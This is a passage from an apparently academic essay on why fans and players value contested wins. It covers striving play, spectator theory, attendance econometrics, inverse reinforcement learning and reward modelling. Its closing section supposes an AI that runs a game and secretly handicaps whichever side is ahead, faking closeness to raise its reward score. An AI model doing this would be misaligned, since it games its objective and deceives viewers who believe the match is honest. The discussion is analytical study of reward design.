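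Nguyen distinguishes the goal players pursue during a game from their purpose in playing it. When you play charades at a party, your goal is to win, but your purpose may be to have fun. If you are so competitive that you make everybody miserable, you may win but completely fail to achieve your purpose.

In what Nguyen calls achievement play, people play because they want to win, either for its own sake or for what winning brings, such as prize money. In striving play, they take on the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle, but they really want to win while they play. Friends playing a new board game can get sweaty and nervous about collecting green tokens, although they had no interest in the tokens an hour earlier and will sweep them into a bag afterward.

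A striving player can therefore want to win and also not want a guaranteed win. During the game, she tries to win by every means the rules allow. When she decides what to play, and against whom, she looks for a game she will have to work to win. A guaranteed win would satisfy the wish to win that she adopted for the game, but it would defeat her reason for adopting it. Pascal's gambler, who has to want the money while he plays, could be a striving player too, in which case he wouldn't need to deceive himself.

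People often adopt an aim for the sake of something else. As Camp notes, they take up knitting or kickboxing for their health or for company. It is harder to forget the larger purpose while playing. A friend of Nguyen's was losing badly at Monopoly to his ten-year-old son, who wanted the fun of beating him to last. Whenever his father was about to go broke, the boy slipped him some cash, but by then he was no longer trying to win.

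In Nguyen's own example, he plays racquetball against his spouse as hard as he can but says he would refuse free lessons, because the matches would be less exciting if either of them became much better. Lessons are within the rules, so someone who cared only about winning should take them. But he might refuse because he wants an uncertain result or wants his spouse to keep enjoying the game, so his refusal doesn't show that he values difficulty.

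Party games such as Twister, where players try to keep their balance in awkward positions, are better evidence that people can adopt the aim of winning temporarily. The best part is when everybody collapses, but the collapse is funny only if they were trying to stay up.

Achievement players can also refuse some guaranteed wins, though for a different reason. A chess player who wants to beat a strong opponent won't get what she wants by bribing that opponent. But she wouldn't mind becoming so good that she always won, which a striving player might find sad.

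### What a spectator can value in someone else's struggle

If struggle is good because it exercises the will or achieves something, the good seems to belong to the person who struggles, not to a spectator, who doesn't climb the mountain or find the winning move.

Dixon (2001), in *The Ethics of Supporting Sports Teams*, distinguishes two kinds of fan. The partisan is loyal to one team, perhaps because she grew up near it. The purist supports whichever team he thinks plays the game best. Dixon originally considered partisans morally superior, provided they didn't excuse everything their team did, but later withdrew this claim.

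Stephen Mumford, in a chapter of O'Hear's *Philosophy and Sport* (2013), describes a purist who watches sport for its beauty and drama and may not care who wins. Even such a fan has reason to want the players to aim at winning rather than at beauty, because a footballer who stops trying to win and starts juggling the ball to please the crowd is no longer playing football.

Mumford asks us to imagine a world without sport, where people already admire the human body in motion. They would have good reason to invent races and jumping contests, because trying to win makes people run faster and stretch further. A purist spectator may not care who wins, but she depends on players who care a great deal. She also depends on the contest being genuine. Mumford says that when we learn somebody scripted the result, we feel cheated and realize the drama was an illusion.

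Mumford's partisan prefers an ugly win to a beautiful defeat and doesn't mind if the opponents play badly. Morgan (2026), in *What Fictionalists Get Wrong About the Value of Winning*, offers a reason for even this fan to refuse a guaranteed win. The philosopher Kendall Walton had suggested that fans make believe that winning matters, much as people watching a horror film make believe that the monster is real. This would explain how they can scream through a game and forget it soon afterwards. Morgan replies that committed fans remember great wins and bitter defeats for years, and that they care about winning because it is a real achievement. If so, they should want their team to earn its wins, because beating a bribed opponent is not an achievement.

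Morgan also notes that children's games such as rock-paper-scissors and games of pure chance attract hardly any fans, although their results can be very uncertain. This fits his view that fans care about skill and achievement, but it doesn't show that achievement explains partisans' passion. Many partisans celebrate a lucky win, or one that followed a referee's mistake, and they care much less about equally fine achievements by other teams.

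*A Partisan's Paradox* (Davis, 2025) describes how fans look forward to a tough contest and remember it fondly, yet during the match want their team to build a decisive lead as quickly as possible. This resembles striving play, since the wish for an easy win lasts only as long as the game. A player has to want to win in order to struggle at all. The fan's wish doesn't help the team, but without it a close match would be much less tense.

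One possible explanation is that these fans are purists before and after the match and partisans during it. Mumford has a similar theory. He thinks most fans switch between the two ways of watching, so one fan might spend 30 percent of a match as a purist and another fan 40 percent. *Perception, Aspects and Explanation*, which describes his theory, questions whether a spectator must always be watching in one of these two ways. Davis called Mumford's partisan a chimera in *The Purist/Partisan Spectator Discourse* (2018), and later denied that a clash between purism and partisanship adequately explains the paradox. He gives more weight to the stories fans tell about themselves and their teams, and thinks some of the conflict may be impossible to remove.

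A hard-won victory makes a better story than an easy one, but a fan can enjoy the story only once the danger of losing has passed. At half-time he would probably say he wanted an easy win, even if by the next morning he preferred a hard-won one.

### A life without necessary work

Suits thought playing games was the ideal of existence. He imagined a utopia in which machines read people's minds and immediately supply whatever people want. Nobody there has to do anything, so people do things for their own sake. Hurka (2019) explains that they would build houses by carpentry and bricklaying because doing so takes skill. Building a house by hand would be a game, since a machine could have produced it at once.

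Hurka thinks Suits's utopia would lack something good. Its residents could go through every procedure doctors follow today, but nobody would recover because of them. In *Games and the Good*, he borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about someone who spends his life trying to save Venice. If the city survives because of him, his life's work is better in itself than if the city is destroyed. No one in the utopia could do anything like this, because nothing there needs saving.

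This isn't a reason to preserve disease or keep Venice in danger. Hurka compares the loss to one described by the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that the best possible world would contain no compassion for real pain, even though such compassion is very good. Hurka allows that a utopia of games could still be better on balance than any world where people have necessary work to do.

The philosopher Christopher Yorke objects instead that we can't understand what Suits is recommending. Suits said people should start designing wonderful games for utopia now, but he didn't describe them. Yorke works out which games Suits's utopians could not play. The utopians harm nobody, which rules out boxing. They would soon tire of games of pure chance, and of games such as noughts and crosses that anyone can solve. Yorke thinks that with endless time to study they would tire even of chess. Any games left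 must be so unlike ours that we can't know what they are, or whether we would want to spend our lives playing them.

Some of these exclusions are too quick. In a world with perfect medicine, a boxer's injuries might heal by the evening. People could also switch games whenever one became dull, so no single game would have to last forever. Some familiar games have no final victory. Nguyen mentions Suits's own example of a table-tennis rally in which the players try to keep the ball going as long as they can. Such games show that the idea is intelligible, but they don't show that anyone would still enjoy a rally after a thousand years.

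Yorke also argues that humans are problem-solving animals, and that we can't imagine what people with no needs would be like. This is more convincing if the utopians have no needs of any kind. If they merely have plenty of food and housing, they may still want friendship, love and the respect of other people, and machines might not be able to supply these on demand.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a similar future in his essay "High Challenge". He jokes that if people played games only for the rewards, the perfect game would be a screen that announced that they had won. He thinks a lasting purpose must be good to pursue as well as to achieve. In a race, it matters to him that the other runners are real, that you could lose, and that you run with your own strength and willpower. But he thinks that someone who had spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer should buy one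 if an alien offered it for thirty dollars, because the patients' suffering matters far more than the researcher's enjoyment of the search.

In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky asks whether a good life needs pain as well as challenge. He points out that good stories and good lives have different requirements. Stories in which everything goes right are almost unbearable to read, but most people's lives don't seem emptier for lacking the dangers that fictional characters face. He suggests that stories may need only striving, not suffering. This fits games such as chess, where a player can work hard and lose without coming to any harm.

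George Orwell thought that people could imagine happiness only as relief from effort or pain. Yudkowsky says he has never heard that people born unable to feel physical pain find a lack of pleasure intolerable. This is only an impression, and it concerns only physical pain. He would prefer a world that still has broken hearts but not the kinds of suffering that destroy people, though he admits that he may simply be afraid of a larger change.

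In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would do in a "solved world", where technology can do everything better than they can. One of his answers, close to Suits's, is that people can give themselves artificial purposes, and can choose goals that require their own effort, so that no machine can reach the goals for them. Bostrom also thinks that some purposes could survive without anyone inventing them, because people may care who does a thing. If your grandmother wants you to visit her, a robot can't go in your place. Her happiness gives the visit a point that a round of golf doesn't have, and the visit can be worthwhile even if it takes no effort.

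## What behaviour can reveal about why people watch and play

A philosopher can stipulate why an imaginary player turns down an easy win, but researchers who study real fans and players mostly see only what they do. Different motives can lead to the same choice, as with Nguyen's racquetball lessons. Economists have this problem with ticket sales, and simple algebra shows exactly which motives they can't tell apart using the sales data.

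### Three motives and two coefficients

In the model that Humphreys and Zhou used for baseball attendance, p is the probability that the home team wins. A home win is worth h to the fan, so the chance of seeing one is worth hp. The fan may also like uncertainty, which adds u × p(1 − p).

Finally, the fan compares the result with what they expected. Suppose the home team has an 80 percent chance. A win is then only 0.2 better than expected, while a defeat is 0.8 worse. Let each unit of pleasant surprise add g to the fan's enjoyment and each unit of disappointment subtract d. The win happens 80 percent of the time and adds 0.2g, and the defeat happens 20 percent of the time and subtracts 0.8d. The average effect is 0.16g − 0.16d. For any p, it is −(d − g) × p(1 − p). If b stands for d − g, the fan's net loss aversion, then:

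expected value = constant + hp + up(1 − p) − bp(1 − p)

Loss aversion and the taste for uncertainty therefore have the same shape and opposite signs. An even match attracts a fan who enjoys doubt and puts off a fan who dreads disappointment. Multiplying out the brackets gives:

expected value = constant + (h + u − b)p + (b − u)p²

A regression of attendance on p and p² gives two coefficients. Their sum is h, and the coefficient on p² is b − u. We can't calculate b or u separately because there are three motives and only two coefficients. Economists call this an identification problem. More seasons of ticket sales would make both coefficients more precise but would still not show how much fans like uncertainty.

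Humphreys and Zhou estimated the coefficients from about 12,000 major league games played between 2006 and 2010. They got −1.171 for p and 1.216 for p². So h is 0.045, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and b − u is 1.216. Here are two kinds of fan who fit these numbers equally well:

| | First fan | Second fan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home-win preference, h | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Taste for uncertainty, u | 0 | 2 |
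| Net loss aversion, b | 1.216 | 3.216 |
| Coefficient on p | −1.171 | −1.171 |
| Coefficient on p² | 1.216 | 1.216 |
| Extra value of an even match over a certain result, with no team to support | 0 | 0.5 |

At home, the two fans would choose the same games. Suppose they go on holiday and can buy tickets for a match between two teams they have never heard of. With no team to support, h and b are both zero. The first fan doesn't care how even the match is, while the second would much rather see an even one. The model measures value in the logarithm of attendance, so a difference of 0.5 means that in a town full of fans like the second, the crowd would be roughly 65 percent larger for the even match. A system that recommended matches based on their purchases at home would treat the two fans alike, and would be wrong about at least one of them.

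Humphreys and Zhou acknowledge that they can't rule out a taste for uncertainty, but they conclude that it matters least of the three motives. Their estimates don't support that conclusion, since u is more than forty times as large as h for the second fan.

Humphreys and Zhou also adjusted for team quality by replacing p with the part of it that the teams' identities don't explain. The two coefficients then add up to 0.141, which is clearly different from zero, and they take this as evidence that fans want home wins. But they describe the adjusted p as the residual from a regression, which would average zero. If they used it in that form, the coefficients no longer add up to h, so the unadjusted result is easier to interpret.

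Coates and Humphreys (2020), in *Outcome uncertainty, home-win preference, and econometric identification of the game uncertainty–attendance relationship*, suggest that this problem may explain why attendance studies disagree. It could explain part of the disagreement, because if b and u are close in size, a slightly more partisan crowd could turn a hill-shaped curve into a valley-shaped one even though everyone in the crowd likes uncertainty. But the problem is about how to interpret a curve, and researchers also disagree about the curve itself, sometimes for the same league.

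### Certain wins

Taken literally, the baseball curve predicts that a game the home team is certain to win would draw about 39 percent more people than an evenly matched one.

The data included no game that the home team was certain to win. The home team's chance of winning averaged 0.542, with a standard deviation of 0.081, so a certain win is more than five standard deviations above the average. Most games fell between about 0.38 and 0.70, and within that range the fitted curve changes attendance by only about 6 percent. The 39 percent figure comes from extending a slight curve far beyond the range of the games used to fit it.

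This is risky because the same formula makes an implausible prediction about certain losses. Because h is almost zero, the curve is nearly symmetrical, and it predicts that a game the home team is certain to lose would draw about a third more people than an even game. The prediction about certain wins has no better support.

Van der Burg objects in *Competitive balance and demand for European men's football* that such a curve can turn only once, and the same objection applies here. A curve that dips in the middle has to keep rising until a home win is certain, whatever fans would really do. A more flexible curve avoids this, but only where there are games to fit it to. No curve fitted to ordinary games could pick up what changes at p = 1, where the visitors can no longer win, so the outcome is no longer contested and fans may stop thinking of the event as a match.

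A flexible curve also wouldn't separate u from b unless the two motives had different shapes. They might, if Van der Burg is right that extra doubt matters less once a match is already very uncertain. But to use this difference, researchers would have to know the shapes in advance, and they can't learn them from the attendance figures.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Computer scientists study a more general version of the problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes an agent's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Developers may prefer this to copying the behaviour, because a program that has correctly inferred a driver's goals could handle roads the driver never used, or drive better than the driver did.

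Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Even if the program knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, many reward functions would make that behaviour the best possible. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a reward of zero for everything, which makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell proposed picking a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward, but it doesn't provide evidence that the chosen function is the true one.

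Suppose two chess players both want to win, but the second also gets 5 points of pleasure on taking the lead and loses those 5 points when the lead disappears or the game ends. Over a whole game, the extra pleasure and pain always cancel out, so the two players should choose the same moves. The second player still has a much more emotional game, and an observer who cared about how the players felt could not tell from the moves which player was which.

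Computer scientists call this kind of adjustment potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a result, which goes back to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, about an agent that usually picks better options but sometimes makes random errors. If two reward functions lead such an agent to the same behaviour in the same environment, they differ only by an adjustment like the chess player's. Behaviour therefore reveals a good deal, provided the agent chooses in this way and the observer knows how it does so.

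*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to problems with continuous ranges of situations and actions. It also allows for a second gap, since the reward can take any value on paths the agent never follows. The certain win is again an example, because fans who have never had the chance to attend one have not shown how much they would like it.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) attributes the ambiguity to the fact that choices depend only on differences between the values of the options. To get a single answer, the researcher has to add a constraint, such as fixing the value of one option. Humphreys and Zhou set the value of not going to the game at zero. This doesn't harm predictions of ticket sales, but it means the sales can't show whether fans enjoy the game or only find it slightly less dull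 than staying home.

More varied observations can help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that an observer can identify the reward function of this kind of noisily rational agent by seeing it act on the same function in sufficiently different environments, or with two different levels of patience. The holiday match provides similar variation for the two baseball fans by changing which of their motives are active.

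### Values and mistakes

All these results depend on an assumption about how preferences lead to actions. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that most methods use one of three standard assumptions, under all of which people do what is best for them, apart from random noise. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as putting things off, misjudging probabilities and forgetting what they enjoyed.

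Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who sees only a person's actions and doesn't know how rational the person is. They split the person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any set of wants unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

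Take a supporter who stays at home whenever a match looks close. Three absurd explanations fit her behaviour perfectly:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces these actions regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, for its own sake, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants to do the opposite of everything she does, and is perfectly irrational.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't reject these explanations on the grounds that a sensible one is simpler. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. Each absurd explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible one also has to specify the person's biases in detail. For example, people will pay more or less for a product after thinking about an irrelevant number, and this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing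 a sensible explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and plans backwards, adds almost nothing to its length.

This part of the argument is less secure than the first. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are complicated, giving reasons but no proof. The theorem that any reward function can fit the behaviour doesn't depend on that conjecture.

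Observing the person in more situations doesn't solve this problem either, though it can resolve the ambiguities that Cao and colleagues address. Even on holiday, the backwards supporter would behave exactly like the ordinary one. This might not matter in science because, as the blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable for making predictions. It matters for preferences because a system that tries to give people what they want would act in opposite ways depending on which explanation it accepted.

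Nobody seriously thinks football fans want the opposite of what their behaviour suggests. People interpret each other fairly well and often agree about who is being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that a machine would need some of these too.

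Loss aversion is a realistic case in which the choice of assumption matters. The supporter may avoid close matches because defeats hurt her more than wins please her, in which case avoiding them is sensible. Or she may overestimate how bad a defeat will feel, and would be glad afterwards if somebody persuaded her to go. Her ticket purchases are the same in both cases, but a helpful friend would suggest an easy match in the first and a close one in the second.

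### How fans feel after matches

One way to check is to ask fans how they feel. *Is Football a Matter of Life and Death* (Dolton and MacKerron, 2018), a preliminary paper, uses data from Mappiness, a phone app that asks people at random moments how happy they are. The paper covers three seasons of English and Scottish league matches and analyses about two million answers from 32,201 people, most of whom were not necessarily football fans.

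Dolton and MacKerron counted as fans the users who were within 500 metres of a football stadium on a match day and told the app they were at a sporting event. They worked out each fan's team from the matches the fan attended, and assumed that anyone they saw at only one match supported the home side. They could then follow fans' moods after other matches too. The table shows how far happiness, on a scale from 0 to 100, was above or below each person's usual level in the hour after a match.

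| | Win | Draw | Defeat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All supporters | +3.9 | −3.2 | −7.8 |
| Supporters at the stadium | +9.8 | −3.1 | −14.0 |
| Odds favoured their team | +3.1 | −4.1 | −10.0 |
| Odds favoured the opponents | +7.0 | −1.9 | −6.3 |

For comparison, listening to music goes with an increase of about 3 points, and being ill in bed with a fall of 19.

Dolton and MacKerron conclude that football makes its followers less happy on average, and ask why anyone would put up with it. MacKerron says in the University of Sussex's *Football makes fans less happy* that most fans would tell you football makes them happy. If the finding is right, fans' choices and statements both suggest that football makes them happy, when on average it lowers their mood.

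The size of the effect is less clear than the paper suggests. It puts the harm from a defeat at about four times the benefit of a win, but its hourly estimates for the first five hours imply a ratio below two. Over that period, a win adds 9.9 point-hours of happiness (a point-hour is one extra point for one hour) and a defeat takes away 17.8. If a team wins three matches in eight and loses three in eight, its supporters lose about 4 point-hours per match on average. If it wins 60 percent of its matches and loses only 20 percent, they gain about 1.5.

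*Are Football Fans Irrational?*, NIESR's summary of the research, confirms that these sums also leave out moods during the match. Fans may well have been too absorbed to answer their phones when a goal went in. An extra 2 points of happiness over two hours would cancel the average loss. The analysis also controls for what people were doing, including being at a sporting event, so its total for football may leave out the ordinary pleasure of a day at the match.

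People at the stadium fared better. They were 7.9 points happier than usual in the hour before kick-off. With the same mix of match results as before, their mood in the hour after the match would average only about 2.3 points below normal. These estimates are imprecise, especially those for after the match, but they give little reason to think that buying a ticket is irrational.

The results by betting odds bear on the baseball puzzle because they provide evidence about loss aversion without using ticket sales. Fans lost 10.0 points after an unexpected defeat and gained only 7.0 after an unexpected win, but that gap isn't clear evidence of loss aversion, because it was about as large when the odds predicted the result (6.3 points lost and 3.1 gained). Surprise therefore added about 4.0 points to the gain from a win and 3.8 to the loss from a defeat. In Humphreys and Zhou's model, b is the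 difference between those two effects of surprise, and here it is almost zero. The margins of error are large enough to hide a substantial difference in either direction. *Mappiness*, a later presentation by MacKerron and Dolton covering matches from 2010 to 2017, reports preliminary evidence of loss aversion.

*Emotional driving* (2026) uses traffic speeds near Florida stadiums to study fans' feelings. After American football games that the odds had predicted would be close, cars within 3 kilometres travelled up to 3 miles per hour faster if the home team had lost than if it had won. The effect was strongest after these games, not after unexpected defeats. This suggests that a tense match may make losing worse even when the defeat is no great surprise, a downside of suspense that p(1 − p) doesn't capture well. But the data are average speeds, so they don't show which drivers had been at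 the game or how they felt. There was also no such effect after basketball games.

Dolton and MacKerron list eight reasons why fans might keep following their team anyway. Some would be mistakes, such as always overestimating their team's chances, or chasing the memory of one great win as an addict chases a first high. Others are pleasures that the survey may have missed, such as seeing goals. The rest are motives other than mainly feeling good, such as wanting to belong to a group or to find out how the story ends. After Sunderland were relegated to the third tier of English football in 2018, a BBC reporter asked a nine-year-old supporter whether he would still go next season. He replied, "Of course, you never know, they might even win some games".

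His answer fits optimism, loyalty and a love of football. A happiness score would help show whether he enjoyed the season, but a low score wouldn't show that he was wrong to go.

### People who stay longer than they want

Fans at least decide to buy a ticket, but much of the behaviour that online companies record involves smaller decisions, such as whether to watch one more video. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to eating crisps at a party. A guest who has emptied the bowl may want the host either to refill it or to take it away.

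Their model divides a person into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a thoughtful self, which decides whether to visit a site and would like to leave at some point. Each item has a value v to the thoughtful self as long as that self is still interested, and time spent on the site costs W per item. After each item, the thoughtful self stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self wants another item with probability m, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, and while it does, the person can't leave. On average:

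session length = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

The first part of each formula covers the time when the thoughtful self wants to be there, and the second covers the time after that, when the person gains nothing and keeps losing W.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.8 and m is 0. The user looks at 5 items on average and gets a value of 5. The company then tries two changes:

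| | Average session | Items the user wanted | Value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original site | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting items (q rises to 0.9) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish items (m rises to 5/6) | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Both changes double the average session length, but one doubles the value to the user while the other destroys it. A company that judged its success by how long users stayed would consider them equally good, even if it wanted only to please its users.

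If the items became any more moreish than in the last row, the thoughtful self would stop visiting. The company would see sessions get longer until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the site with the longest sessions gives the user no value.

Suspense could work like moreishness. The *Counter-Strike* viewers who stayed for another round when the score was close may have been enjoying themselves, or they may have kept watching despite wanting to stop. A match also has an ending, unlike a stream of videos. The model treats every item as a fresh draw from the same supply, so it can't represent a viewer who sits through a slow first half to see the finish.

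A bigger question is whether the thoughtful self is always right. Kleinberg and colleagues treat its wishes as the person's actual preferences, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. That is reasonable for crisps, but it can fail for a fan who means to go to bed at ten and stays up for a penalty shoot-out. If she is glad the next morning that she stayed up, she was better off following the impulse than the plan. What she endorses then differs from what her thoughtful self wanted at ten o'clock.

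Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they had wanted to stay. In the example, the answers would distinguish the two changes, because one user wanted 10 items and the other wanted 5. They warn against making minimal regret the goal, because people who never visit have nothing to regret. Companies could also ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the material is probably valuable but hard to put down.

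### Data that could separate the motives

The most direct way to measure the taste for uncertainty, u, is to study people with no team to support. Their h and b should be zero, so any preference they have for even matches is u. If neutral viewers had a u of 0.5, and the baseball fans liked uncertainty equally, the fans' loss aversion would have to be 1.716. The evidence on neutrals conflicts, since the American television audiences preferred even games and the German survey respondents did not. Neutral viewers may also pick a favourite once the match starts, often the underdog, and devoted fans may have had different tastes from neutrals even before they became fans.

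An experiment could solve some of these problems by randomizing the odds. A games company could give one side a random handicap, announce the odds, and see which matches people chose to watch. The players would be equally good at every level of p, and the experiment could include near-certain wins, so researchers would not have to guess at the ends of the curve. This would produce a much better curve, but the curve would still have the same two coefficients, so the experiment by itself would not separate u from b.

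The experiment would also have to randomize who has something to lose. Half the viewers could receive a small prize if a particular side won, and the other half nothing. The curve for viewers without a prize would give u, and the curve for the others would give b − u. This assumes that the prize doesn't change the taste for uncertainty. A few dollars may also be a poor substitute for a long-time fan's attachment to a team.

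Ratings before and after matches could measure loss aversion separately. Fans would say before the match how likely they thought a win was, and afterwards how they felt. The researcher could then estimate how much more a win pleases, and how much more a defeat hurts, when it is less expected. The difference between these two effects is b. Mappiness comes close, but it uses bookmakers' odds for fans' expectations. To combine b with ticket sales and work out u, the researcher would still need to know how many points of happiness are worth one ticket. Ratings during the match would also help, since that is when suspense occurs.

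None of this would show what fans think should count. To find out, a researcher could show each fan a record of the past season, including the matches they watched, the hours they spent and how they felt before, during and after each match, and then ask what they would change. One supporter might decide to skip the close matches. Another might see how miserable she was and still renew her season ticket, because she thinks misery is part of being a supporter.

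A researcher would need to check such answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. Davis's fans also change their minds once the match is over. The researcher could ask during and after matches, vary the order of the questions, and ask again a month later. If a fan's answers still disagreed, the researcher would have to decide which of them should count, and could not settle that by collecting more data of the same kind.

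## How preference learning and optimization treat contests

Developers who train AI systems on human preferences also have to decide which answers should count. As part of that decision, they choose what the system's score can depend on.

An outcome-only objective scores only the final result. A chess program that earns one point for any win gets the same point for an easy win in 15 moves as for an 80-move comeback from a losing position. A history-dependent objective also scores the course of events, so it could give the comeback a higher score.

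An outcome-only objective works well if the aim is just a strong chess program, but it favors certain wins over contested ones. The margin of victory doesn't affect the score, so a certain win by one pawn is worth more than a probable win by a queen. Any chance of losing lowers the expected score, so training reduces that chance wherever possible. An AI teammate in a video game, trained the same way, would make winning as certain as it could, even if the human player wanted some doubt about the result.

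### From comparisons to scores

Preference learning often relies on comparisons. Raters look at two matches, or two replies from a chatbot, and pick the one they prefer. The developers then train a reward model, a program that gives each item a score, so that the scores predict the raters' choices. The usual formula goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

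*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) explains that the formula follows if each rater has a value for each item, adds random noise of a particular kind, and picks the item with the higher total. Two items with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. The higher-scored item has a 73 percent chance if the gap is 1 and an 88 percent chance if it is 2. Training raises the score of the item the rater chose and lowers the score of the other, with larger changes when the formula gave that choice a lower probability. Developers then train a second system to produce items with high scores.

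Suppose supporters compare matches that their team won, and prefer a 3–2 win to a 5–0 win 65 percent of the time. To reproduce this, the model has to score the 3–2 win higher by ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. But if the model receives only the word "win" for each match, it gives both matches the same score. The formula then predicts 50 percent, no matter how many comparisons are collected.

A developer could easily miss the mistake, because the model can still predict that supporters prefer wins to defeats. On pairs of wins, its average log loss is 0.693, but even a perfect model's would be 0.647, so the raters would seem to be choosing more or less at random.

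The missing 0.62 could matter a great deal once another system optimizes the score. Suppose the supporters also prefer a 5–0 win to a defeat 90 percent of the time, a gap of 2.20. If a defeat scores 0, a 5–0 win scores 2.20 and a 3–2 win scores 2.82. Suppose also that a cautious style of play wins 5–0 in 95 percent of matches, while an open style's wins are all 3–2. Under an outcome-only objective, the cautious style scores higher unless the open style wins at least as often. With the fuller scores, the open style scores higher if it wins more than 74 percent of its matches.

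Supporters might not accept that trade. The 65 percent figure measures how often raters choose the close win, not how much they care. It could come from a hundred people who all lean slightly towards close wins, or from 65 who always prefer them and 35 who always prefer a rout. The score gap is 0.62 in both cases, and the system would give everyone the same kind of match.

### What adding history fixes

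Giving the model the final score solves the problem in the example, but a 3–2 win can still be a comeback from 0–2 or a 3–0 lead that the team nearly threw away. How much the model can learn depends on what it receives:

| What the model receives | Wins it can score differently | Wins it has to score the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Win" | None | 3–2 and 5–0 |
| The final score | 3–2 and 5–0 | A comeback from 0–2 and a nearly wasted 3–0 lead |
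| The order of the goals | The comeback and the nearly wasted lead | A real comeback and one that the losers allowed |
| The order of the goals and a record of any interference | The real comeback and the fake one | Wins that differ in ways nobody recorded |

Many AI systems use a Markov reward, in which each step's score depends only on the current situation and the scores are added up. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed this way. In one example, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction is acceptable. No reward based only on where the robot is and which way it moves makes the four acceptable behaviours score higher than all the others.

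A football example shows why. Suppose a viewer wants each team to win one half of the match and doesn't mind which team wins which. Let H1 and H2 be the rewards when the home team wins the first and second half, and A1 and A2 the rewards when the away team does. The viewer's two favourite matches should have the same total, M:

H1 + A2 = M and A1 + H2 = M

Adding these gives H1 + H2 + A1 + A2 = 2M. So the scores of the two matches in which one team wins both halves also add up to 2M. At least one of them must score M or more, so they can't both score below the matches the viewer wanted. Abel and colleagues use a similar case, in which an agent should take each of two actions in exactly one of two places.

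A designer can fix this by including the winner of the first half in the description of the second. The reward for the second half can then depend on whether a different team wins it. A reward therefore depends on history only when the description of the current situation leaves out the part of the past that matters, and a designer who knows which part that is can add it.

Including the whole past in the state is rarely practical because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. If each minute of a match brings a home goal, an away goal or neither, 90 minutes allow more than 10⁴² histories. This growth is one reason Abel and colleagues studied Markov rewards and left history-based rewards to later work.

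Some of that later work gives the reward model a small memory. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) treats a rater as someone who watches events in order while hidden information builds up. For a football match, that information could be the largest deficit so far, the rater's mood, or a bias in how the rater adds up good and bad moments. A model with memory may therefore learn people's mistakes along with their values.

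*RLAF* (2025) ranks sequences of events using an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states as events happen, instead of people. The paper proves that under certain assumptions an agent trained on these rankings comes close to the best possible behaviour. But someone must already know which sequences are good. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) tries to infer a similar machine from an agent's behaviour by looking for the histories that would rule out the most candidates.

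Judging whole histories also makes it harder to tell what people liked, a problem that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) discusses. A rater who prefers a 3–2 win may have liked the comeback, the late goal or the opponents' good play. Comparing short clips would help separate these, but a comeback is too long to fit in a short clip.

More detail can also reveal disagreements that no single set of scores can represent. Suppose there are three equal groups of fans, with these rankings from best to worst:

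- 3–2, 5–0, 1–0
- 5–0, 1–0, 3–2
- 1–0, 3–2, 5–0

Two-thirds of the fans prefer 3–2 to 5–0, two-thirds prefer 5–0 to 1–0, and two-thirds prefer 1–0 to 3–2. To match each preference, the model needs a score gap of ln 2, or 0.69. But the gaps around the circle must add up to zero, and these add up to 2.08. The model therefore fits best by scoring all three wins equally, as if it had received only the word "win". In tests on real preference data, including ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues found that the total error was often lowest with an intermediate amount of detail.

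### Closeness that the system manufactures

If the developers solve these problems, their system will get a higher score for close matches. If it also runs the game, it can easily raise its score by secretly handicapping whoever is ahead, for example by making the leader's shots slightly less accurate.

In the earlier best-of-three match between equal players, total suspense averages 0.75 and reaches 1 if there is a decider. If the system makes sure that whoever wins the first game loses the second, every match goes to a decider, and viewers who think the match is honest always get a total of 1.

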